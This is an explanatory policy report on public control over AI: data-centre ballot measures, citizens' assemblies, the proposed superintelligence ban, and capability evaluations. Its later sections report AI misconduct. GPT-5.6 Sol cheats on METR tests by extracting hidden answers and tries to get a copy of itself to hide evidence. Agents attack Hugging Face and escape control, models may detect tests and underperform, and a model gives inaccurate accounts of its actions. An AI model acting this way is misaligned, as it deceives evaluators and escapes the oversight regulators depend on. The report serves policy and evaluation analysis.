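A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest new ones train and run AI models. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided local ballot measures about them. Early press reports, using figures from the polling firm Redbud Consulting's online tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), gave a total of 45 measures, of which 33 restrictive ones had passed. Those figures were from early the next morning, when six more results were leaning towards restriction and five places had not reported any votes. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) later reported 44 restrictive results and one in favour of data centres.

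The election encyclopedia Ballotpedia has a slightly lower total, evidently because it included a slightly different set of measures. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) counts 41 measures, and voters chose the more restrictive side in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures that limited or expressed opposition to data centres, including five complete bans, twelve partial bans and three six-month moratoriums. They also defeated 13 measures that would have helped or expressed support for data centres. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for large developments. *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026) reports that voters chose limits in 46 of the 47 measures decided that year up to 13 November.

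These results are very one-sided, but the voters were mostly deciding about something other than AI capabilities. In Ohio, which had more measures than any other state, residents told a local reporter that they feared higher electricity bills. WVXU's *Here's how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) also lists noise, pollution, water use and officials' secrecy about projects as concerns. Landes (2026), in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, argues that a town that turns down a large server campus is deciding about permits and who pays, not expressing a view on superintelligence.

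The contents of the measures support this reading. The most common kind capped electricity demand, typically at 25 megawatts, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Such a cap applies equally to a data center that stores bank records and one that trains a hacking model. The model's developer can also build in another county. WVXU expects that Ohio projects already permitted or under construction will largely go ahead.

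Still, the opposition extends beyond people's own communities. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 72% opposed a new data centre in their own community, and 66% opposed new ones anywhere in the country. Higher electricity bills could explain some of that, since they also affect people outside the city where a data centre is built. Some voters may also have used the only question about AI on their ballot to express distrust of the technology. The results don't show how much each motive contributed.

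The votes do show that people will organise when they have a way to force a decision. Of the 38 measures known by September, 31 had reached the ballot through citizens' petitions (Byrne, 2026, *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*). Residents chose to ask about land and electricity because cities control those, whereas no city charter gives residents a say over what a company in San Francisco trains its models to do.

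### Elections and referendums

Elected legislators can make rules that bind every company in the country, but each voter casts only one vote on a candidate's whole programme. Sherrod Brown made opposition to data centres central to his Senate campaign in Ohio and won by 50% to 45.1%. His supporters may have voted for him because of data centres, prices or President Trump, and he can claim a mandate on all three.

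Voters who care most about AI may also have no party to vote for. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 49% trusted neither party to handle AI. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes doubts the party would unite behind such a law. Elections are also slow, since Americans elect a House of Representatives only every two years, while OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within a month of first warning about it.

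A referendum lets voters decide a single issue on its own, and the result can bind the government. In June 2026, Monterey Park, California, voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centres. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that only another vote by residents can lift the ban.

However, the result depends on the question put to voters. In Clarksville, Arkansas, opponents of a data centre collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums, scheduled for 1 December, on whether to uphold city ordinances authorising up to $50 billion and $5 billion in bonds. McCauley points out that neither was a direct vote on whether to build the data centre. A question about AI capabilities would be even harder to write, and its wording would stay fixed while the models changed. The United States also has no procedure for a national referendum,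 so a binding vote could take place only in a state or city.

Low turnout can also cause efforts to give the public a say to fail. Facebook once let its users vote on some of its policies, and Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, says this failed because too few took part.

### Citizens' assemblies

Organisers of a citizens' assembly choose ordinary people by lot, usually adjusting the draw so that the group resembles the population in age, sex and other respects. The members hear from experts, question them, discuss the problem in small groups and agree on recommendations. The method suits a subject on which a third of the public has no opinion, because members get time and information that poll respondents do not. It also requires much less of everyone else, which partly answers Himmelreich's objection that mass participation takes too many resources.

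Ireland and France have held well-known citizens' assemblies, and the French one was on climate. The citizens' board that judged genetic research in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the 1970s is a closer precedent for AI, though the city appointed its members instead of choosing them by lot.

Frazier proposes a similar body for AI, a "People's AI Constitution Council" of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would serve for two years after three months of instruction. The council would select three "constitutions", documents that set out the values and rules a model should follow, from candidates submitted by companies, research organisations and public petitions. A developer could ignore all three, but it could not then sell its models under federal contracts that require one of them. This would give developers a reason to follow the council's choices without a new criminal law or licence.

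The Council would depend heavily on the experts from government and industry who wrote its course, and a federal testing centre would check the candidate documents. Chance also matters in a group of this size. If 55% of the public favoured a proposal, a simple random draw of 100 people would still produce a majority against it about 13% of the time, even before any discussion. A constitution governs how a model behaves, so it would not limit what the model is able to do.

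In *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, the political theorist Landemore proposes consulting the whole world. AI models would first ask hundreds of millions of people what the technology should and should not do, and produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then discuss and revise the draft online. National assemblies would feed into a final global assembly, which could replace the draft. She would use the companies' own chatbots because, she argues, nothing else reaches so many people so quickly.

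This would partly address the boundary problem, since foreigners would take part. But the companies whose power is in question would own the systems that summarise the answers. Landemore acknowledges this, and also cites an Economist investigation of 25 frontier models, many of which expressed more extreme values than the average person in the 88 countries compared. She would let the human assemblies correct the systems' draft. The final text would still not be legally binding. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which has influenced governments for decades even though many of its signatories violate it.

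### What the companies have tried

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked roughly 1,000 Americans to propose and assess rules for an AI system to follow. Staff merged duplicates, altered the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. Landemore reports that in some areas the model was less biased than one trained on Anthropic's own rules. Anthropic was not obliged to use any of the public's rules, but Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025) report in *Democratic AI is Possible* that it used one in training a model that it released.

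Meta held two "Community Forums" on generative AI, in 2023 and 2024, each with more than 1,000 people from several countries. Participants discussed how chatbots should handle cultural sensitivities, how open they should be with users, and what should happen to people's data. Meta used the participants' opinions to inform its policies and products but was not bound by them.

OpenAI took a less direct approach in 2023 and paid ten teams, chosen from nearly 1,000 applicants, to develop methods of collecting the public's views. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks it fell far short of what a company with OpenAI's reach could have done. In the largest exercise, in 2025, Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries within a week. The interviewer asked how they used AI and what they hoped to use it for, which a company would want to know about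 its customers anyway.

These exercises were mostly about how a model should behave or what people wanted from it. The companies alone decided whether to create a more capable model.

### The Democracy Levels

Ovadya and colleagues rank public processes by how much power an organisation hands over to them. The organisation can be a company or a regulator. Their example is a set of rules about how far an AI system may go in persuading people:

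| Level | What the public process does | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | The organisation writes them alone |
| 1 | Gives advice when asked | The organisation interprets the advice as it likes |
| 2 | Produces a complete decision | The rules take effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria set in advance |
| 3 | Makes a binding decision | The rules take effect as written, if they are feasible |
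| 4 | Starts automatically and makes a binding decision | A stated event, such as the coming deployment of a new model, triggers the process |
| 5 | Also governs the process itself | Public bodies that check one another decide when and how to revise the rules |

Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's forums at level 1 and say Anthropic's exercise arguably belongs there too. OpenAI's programme was also advisory, so it can't rank any higher. Anthropic could have reached level 2 by deciding in advance how it would edit the public's rules and on what grounds it could reject them.

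The ranking measures only power. Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about posts on the company's platforms, is at level 4 when it rules on a particular post, because those rulings are binding. But most of its members are lawyers, former policymakers and people from large civil-society organisations, and Meta did not design it to represent users. Ovadya and colleagues therefore assess the quality of a process separately, including whether participants are representative and well informed. They warn that giving binding power to a poor process can lock in a bad decision.

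Level 4 has a local precedent. In November, voters in Grove City, Ohio, decided that any development using more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day will need their approval in a binding vote. A legislature could attach the same kind of requirement to an AI capability threshold, with an assembly or Congress making the decision, provided that someone could measure the capability reliably.

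### Market research or a first step?

The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, says that OpenAI's programme looks like "market research masquerading as a public good". A company that consults people learns what its customers will tolerate and earns some goodwill without giving up any power. The institute also observes that the experiments had no connection to OpenAI's decisions about what to release. It finds little substance in the rules that participants contributed to Anthropic's exercise, such as "AI should be more convenient", and blames the organisers for not explaining enough about the technology.

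The objection is right about who holds the power, but it is less fair to Anthropic's exercise, which changed how a model behaved rather than just recording what people liked. The institute accepts that OpenAI's programme was a first step towards legitimacy. Ovadya and colleagues defend small steps because companies and the public both need experience before they can run a binding process well, and an organisation that takes on too much at once may discredit the idea.

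That defence would be more convincing if the companies had since taken a second step. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude. According to Landemore, a small internal team wrote it with help from the model and a few outside experts. The 2023 exercise had dealt with the same subject, so the company had gone back almost to level 0.

A company that wanted to go further would also have to make its promise hard to break. Anthropic could withdraw a promise to obey a citizens' assembly as easily as it dropped its pledge to pause. Ovadya and colleagues list the legal and technical ability to bind oneself as one of the conditions for handing over power. For a decision about capabilities, a binding commitment would probably require a statute or a contract that outsiders could enforce in court.

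## What would a ban or a pause forbid?

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would take the decision about the most capable systems away from their developers. It combines a ban with a pause. A ban forbids a kind of system permanently, unless the legislature later repeals it. A pause halts a kind of development until stated conditions hold. Some people in the industry would prefer an agreed slowdown, in which companies keep building more capable systems but do so more slowly.

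Suppose the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, growing eightfold in a year. If companies agreed to let each doubling take eight months, the same growth would take two years. Everyone else would get an extra year to prepare, but AI would still reach the same level. A pause would keep AI at its current level until the conditions for lifting the pause were met, and a ban would make it permanently illegal to pass the forbidden level.

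### Calls for a halt since 2023

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. It asked all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, and asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Elon Musk, who announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. No leading company paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

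The Global Call for AI Red Lines, launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must never cross, and to enforce them. Its examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons, which is a use, and systems that copy themselves without human permission, which is closer to a capability. The deadline is now weeks away. Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up* reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control AI".

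The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence but doesn't say who should impose it. The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed safely and controllably. It is therefore a pause with no set end date, although nobody can be sure that either condition will ever be met.

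In 2026, people inside the AI companies called for a slower pace. Employees published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, in July. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, followed in September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work on their premises and to coordinate their pace with one another, and he wanted countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised that OpenAI would too. Evaluators can tell the public how fast a company is moving, but admitting them doesn't limit how fast it may go.

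### What the Act would do

The Act would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying, acquiring or distributing artificial superintelligence, according to *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (Tom's Guide). The ban would have no end date.

*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that the pause would start at once and apply to "advanced" AI systems, meaning those trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. A kind of licensing would then replace the pause, and any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) reports that companies would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release.

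The department would have a cabinet secretary and a board of expert advisers. It could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or disable it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar dated 3 September, also gives it the job of supervising the destruction of any superintelligence. To destroy a model, a company would have to delete every copy of the numbers that training had produced, and the department could not easily confirm that the company had done so if someone had stolen a copy.

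Company decision-makers and people acting on their own could go to prison for up to 20 years if they recklessly broke certain provisions. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, reports that others could face a ten-year ban from the AI industry. The government could seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

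American criminal law generally treats people as reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it without good reason. This standard suits a technology whose abilities are hard to predict before training. A prosecutor would have to prove that an executive knew that creating a superintelligence was a serious possibility and went ahead, but not that she meant to create one. The executive could know this only if she knew what counted as a superintelligence.

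### Which systems would count as superintelligent?

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence during September. The 3 September summary defines it as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that somebody could easily modify to do so. The 23 September release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". The Standard likewise describes the House bill as covering AI that "surpasses" human abilities across most fields.

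The later wording requires both better performance and greater breadth. The difference is easier to see with invented systems, tested in 100 fields:

| System | "Match or exceed" across "a broad range" | "Exceed" across "most" |
|---|---|---|
| Beats everyone at chess and can do nothing else | Allowed | Allowed |
| Equals the average adult in 90 fields and is worse in 10 | Banned | Allowed |
| Beats the average adult in 40 fields and is worse in 60 | Probably banned | Allowed |
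| Beats the average adult in 80 fields, but leading specialists in only 5 | Depends on which humans count | Depends on which humans count |
| Beats leading specialists in 80 fields | Banned | Banned |

The early wording would have banned AGI as well as superintelligence, because it covered systems that "match" human performance, and AGI as Lazar and Pascal define it only has to equal the median human. The later wording would allow such a system if it only equalled people in most fields.

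OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day the summary came out, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI. If he was right, the early wording would have made Astra illegal on its first day of sale. Under the later wording, its legality would depend on whether it was compared with average adults or leading specialists. A frontier model can probably answer written questions better than the average adult in most academic subjects, since the average adult has never studied most of them. It is much more doubtful that it outperforms leading specialists in most fields. Courts would also have to decide how to count fields, because programming could be one domain or 200 separate tasks.

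An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would set up a federal testing programme. According to Congress Docket, a website that summarises bills, the bill's definition of superintelligence includes long-term autonomous operation as well as superhuman performance. A system that only answered questions, however well, would probably not qualify. The definition therefore leaves out some systems that people could misuse to cause harm, but it more closely matches the concern of the 2026 Act's sponsors, who worry about loss of control.

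Casar himself sometimes describes superintelligence in terms of control, as in Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*, where he calls it AI so powerful that it goes beyond human abilities "to control it or turn it off". This would cover different systems than a definition based on outperforming people. A model could outperform people in most fields and still shut down when told to. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped OpenAI's control without being superintelligent.

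Another test in the Act covers systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A model wouldn't need broad abilities to qualify, so one that excelled only at hacking could meet the test. The 3 September summary gave "undermining the U.S. government" as an example, which a system that wrote effective propaganda might do. The later release mentions only overthrowing the government, a much stricter standard.

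### The precursor characteristics

Casar also highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification more mildly, as a warning sign.

If these traits alone make a system illegal, this part of the Act could affect more companies than the ban on superintelligence. Any chatbot that can play a bluffing game has some capacity to deceive humans. GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its own actions might also count as deception, although they may have been errors. An AI agent that rewrites one of its own software tools is arguably modifying its own functions. Depending on how strictly the Act is read, it might forbid most current frontier models or none of them.

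The weapons example is easier to defend, because few people need a model that can design a biological weapon. But a model that can explain how viruses spread may contain much of the same knowledge, and regulators would need a test to tell the two apart (the next section examines whether they could). Where the law is unclear, developers who risk 20 years in prison would probably avoid even work that might be legal, which some supporters of the Act may welcome. American courts can also strike down a criminal law that is too vague to give people fair warning of what it forbids.

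### What the pause would stop

A company can check before starting a project whether the pause covers it, but can't do so for the ban. The pause depends on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and its threshold is 10^25 operations (1 followed by 25 zeros). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, or about twice the threshold.

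The Act's threshold is therefore stricter than the one in the 2023 letter, which would have allowed companies to keep training models as powerful as GPT-4. It would cover far more than the handful of systems people have in mind when they talk about superintelligence. Epoch AI had already identified more than 30 models above 10^25 by mid-2025. The 2025 testing bill sets its threshold at 10^26, about five times what GPT-4 used (Emerging Technology Observatory, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). Under the 2026 Act, the secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year, and could raise it to exempt older kinds of model or lower it if developers learned to do more with less compute.

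The Standard reports that during the pause nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further, usually on a smaller set of examples. If the pause had begun on 23 September 2026, people could have kept using GPT-6 Astra, but OpenAI could not have released GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved five days later. It presumably also could not have launched GPT-6 Cyber in November.

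Read literally, the rule would also stop some safety work. If users found a new way to get past Astra's restrictions, OpenAI could not train the model to resist it, although it might still add a separate filter. Researchers could not train a large model to test a new method of making such models more honest. An exception for safety work would allow this, but companies would have a reason to call other improvements safety work, since a model that follows instructions better is safer and easier to sell.

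The scope of a pause also depends on whether "deployed" includes use inside a company. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If a developer could keep running its unreleased models on its own computers, the pause might not prevent a similar incident.

The Act doesn't fix the length of the pause. A new agency can take years to start operating. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and the Senate did not confirm its first director until July 2013. A president who opposed AI development could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, while one who supported development would have to quickly build a regulator he might not want so that companies could resume work.

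The Act's pause would end once the regulator had staff and rules, whereas the ban in the Statement on Superintelligence would last until scientists agreed that development was safe. Congress can ensure that the staff and rules are in place, so the pause is more likely to end than the ban. But the pause could end while researchers still disagreed about how to control the systems. The department would then have to refuse charters or approvals if it thought the danger remained.

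### The supporters' case

The sponsors argue that companies should not build more powerful systems when they cannot control the ones they have. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged that their AI systems hacked into other companies, and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the July breach. These incidents are strong evidence for controls on training and testing, but weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because better security might have prevented them and nobody has yet built a superintelligence to study.

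The sponsors also want to hold companies to their own promises. The same release quotes Meta's commitment to "stop development" and OpenAI's to "halt further development" if a model became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023 and dropped it in 2026. Casar told reporters that voluntary commitments based on a company's own tolerance for risk are "not how this works in any other industry". He exaggerates, but drug and airliner makers do need a regulator's approval before they can sell their products.

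A law could also help companies that want to stop but fear falling behind a rival. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries were pausing too. Amodei said the next month that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. An American law would bind every developer in the United States, so they would not have to risk an antitrust suit by agreeing among themselves to stop. It would not bind foreign developers, so it would meet only part of Hassabis's condition and none of Amodei's.

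Some of the companies' employees support the bill. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Both know the technology well and had something to lose by speaking out. But they chose to endorse the bill, so their statements don't show what most of their colleagues think.

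### Objections and replies

When the sponsors announced the bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, called banning advances in AI "a profound mistake". He argues in the foundation's statement (ITIF, 2026) that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and says he is excited about medical breakthroughs too. Researchers could keep using existing models and training specialised ones below the line. AlphaFold 2, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was far below it.

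Castro's objection is much stronger against the pause than against the ban. A new general model might help with drug discovery long before it surpassed humans in most fields, and the pause would delay it. If the delay lasted three years because the department was slow to hire, some patients could die waiting. Supporters of the pause have to argue that the danger avoided is worse, and that argument depends on the same disputed risk estimates as the invented medical case.

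The White House objects that the United States is in a race. "Whoever wins superintelligence wins", Trump said in September, adding that the country was well ahead of China. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before new models are released. Sanders compares an agreement on AI to the nuclear treaty that Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The Act would direct the government to seek international agreements, but the American pause would begin without waiting for one. Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause for that reason.

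Axios reports that other critics see talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype for the industry and would rather address the technology's effects on ordinary life. Companies do benefit when people believe their products are immensely powerful. But the attack on Hugging Face happened regardless of why people talk about it, and a company seeking publicity would be unlikely to want a law that could dissolve it.

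Even some AI safety campaigners hesitate. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bipartisan House bill, is milder. Common Dreams reports that it would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish voluntary guidelines on deploying AI agents safely, so developers could ignore them and train any system they chose.

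Congress could repair much of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act by drafting it more carefully. It could say which humans a system has to surpass, require more than the capacity to deceive before making a system illegal, and let developers train models to fix safety faults during the pause. These changes would not satisfy people who think the United States should build superintelligence first.

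### Prospects in Congress

The Senate bill, S. 5493, went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and the House bill, H.R. 10538, went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Both remain in committee. They will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce the Act.

The bill's chances of a hearing should improve once Democrats control both houses and their committees. Representative Ansari, an original sponsor of the House bill, wants it at the top of the party's agenda on the first day, but the leadership has many other priorities. In the Senate, opponents can usually block a bill that has fewer than 60 votes. Trump could also veto it, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, including many Republicans. Narrower measures have a better chance. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial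 Superintelligence Act* reports that in September ten House members from both parties urged their leaders to speed up other pending AI oversight bills.

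## Can a dangerous capability be measured, and left out of a system?

The Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw AI systems that can help design a biological weapon. To enforce the ban, a regulator needs a test for that ability. Developers also need a way to build useful systems without it, or the rule would ban those systems entirely.

### How a capability evaluation works

In a capability evaluation, a tester gives an AI model tasks that require the ability in question and compares its score with a set threshold. The tester also connects the model to software, called a harness or scaffold, that lets it act. A language model on its own only produces text, so the harness runs the commands the model writes, returns the results, and controls how much of the model's earlier work stays in its input.

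The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested AI models' hacking ability since 2023. It first asked models questions in a chat, then gave them "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. It now also runs simulated multi-step attacks. In 2024 the best models could barely finish beginners' tasks. In April 2026 AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when testers told it to and gave it network access. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that the model could not reliably attack hardened networks on its own. A law against "the ability to attack computer networks" would therefore have to specify how well defended the networks are.

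Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, a process called elicitation. A model may fail a task because it refuses, because the instructions are unclear or because the harness lacks a tool the model needs. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI supplied the final model, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning and a guide to setting up the harness. A high score on a sound test shows that the model has the ability, but even with this much help, a low score may only show that the testers missed the right approach.

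High scores can mislead too if the test is badly made. WMDP-Bio is a widely used set of four-option questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of them right, compared with 25% for random guessing. A law that banned any system scoring above 45% would therefore ban a program that only compared the lengths of the answers. Because of this flaw, the researchers dropped every question that three other models had guessed correctly from the answer options alone.

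### One model on both sides of a legal line

METR measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that the test has more than 100 programming tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a whole day. METR uses the results to estimate the model's "50% time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model can keep running.

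GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, which is its normal practice. It was 71 hours if METR discarded those attempts and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes.

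Scores can depend just as heavily on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

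Suppose a law required government approval for any model with a time horizon of at least 24 hours, or three working days, and for any model that scored at least 80% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games. The second rule would be odd because puzzle games are harmless, but it shows the difficulty of measuring a dangerous capability.

| Model | How the testers ran or scored the test | Result | Approval needed? |
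|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as failure | 11.3 hours | No |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | Yes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Cheating counts as success | Over 270 hours | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard harness | 62.7% | No |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% | Yes |

Even if evaluators agreed on how to count cheating, Sol's status would remain uncertain. The 95% confidence interval around 11.3 hours runs from 5 to 40 hours, so the true figure could easily be above 24. The interval around 71 hours runs from 13 to 11,400. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, relying on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. That is a reasonable way to form an expert opinion, but a company that lost its licence on such grounds would probably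 challenge the decision in court.

How to count cheating depends on what the law is meant to prevent. Under a rule about automating long projects, finding the hidden source code should count as a failure, because it did not show that Sol could do several days of honest programming. But regulators enforcing a rule about hacking or escape should take it seriously, since it showed some skill at getting around barriers.

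When a model's score depends on its harness (the software around it), a safety law should generally go by the higher score, because customers and thieves will use the best software they can get. But nobody knows in advance what the best software will be. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how changes to the harness alone raised GPT-5.6 Sol's results. A model could therefore pass an official test in June and be over the limit in July without any further training. A legislature could allow for this by setting the threshold well below the level it considers dangerous and letting an agency retest models as harnesses improve. The agency would then have a lot of power, since its choice of harness could decide whether a model was legal.

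Comparisons between models can mislead when the scores come from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%. The improvement was large either way, but a legislator who saw only the first comparison would have overestimated it.

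### Models that notice the test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only while they lasted. An AI model could do something similar without anyone programming it to. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol had substantial awareness of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. A model that can distinguish a test from ordinary work could behave better during the test, or do worse on purpose at a task that would get it restricted, so the regulator would know only how it behaves during tests.

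METR found Sol's visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehaved much less visibly, METR might become more worried, because those models could have learned to avoid detection. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A law that required a clean test result would give companies a reason to train a model until the visible signs disappeared, even if the underlying problem remained.

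According to METR, testing before release cannot rule this out, and checking would require deep access to a company's internal systems. A legal standard would have to cover records of how the model behaves in the company's own work as well as test results. The evaluator would also need more independence than METR had, since METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve its post. METR says OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

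### Skills that attack and defence share

Even with a perfect test, a developer might be unable to remove the forbidden ability without removing others. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the general-purpose model as "strikingly capable" at computer security. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and that the skill came from training in programming, reasoning and working independently. Anthropic could have made the model worse at hacking by making it worse at these other skills, but most customers pay for them.

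*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) separates three abilities: finding a software flaw, turning it into a component of an attack, and joining several components into a complete attack. Mythos Preview's ability to do the last two worried the researchers most. A law could in principle allow only the first, which is what defenders mainly need, but it would also restrict some defensive work. Defenders write working attacks to prove that a flaw matters or to check that a repair holds, and turning a known flaw into an attack takes much the same programming skill as fixing it. The Decoder reports that AISI says these abilities could significantly strengthen defence.

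*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) argues that hazardous and harmless knowledge overlap in biology too, sharing vocabulary, concepts and causal structure, so simple keyword searches cannot separate them. But a biological weapon also depends on particular facts and laboratory techniques, many of which appear in a limited number of specialised papers. A developer can try to keep those papers out of the training data.

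### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues trained several language models from scratch to test how well filtering dangerous biology out of the training text works. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and was trained on 550 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched every document for terms from a list drawn from papers on dangerous biology, and flagged any document that contained at least two. The strictest version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the documents in the main training stage and 9% in the final stage. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it judged harmless, so only about 5% of that stage's documents were removed. Running both programs took less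 than 1% of the computation used for training.

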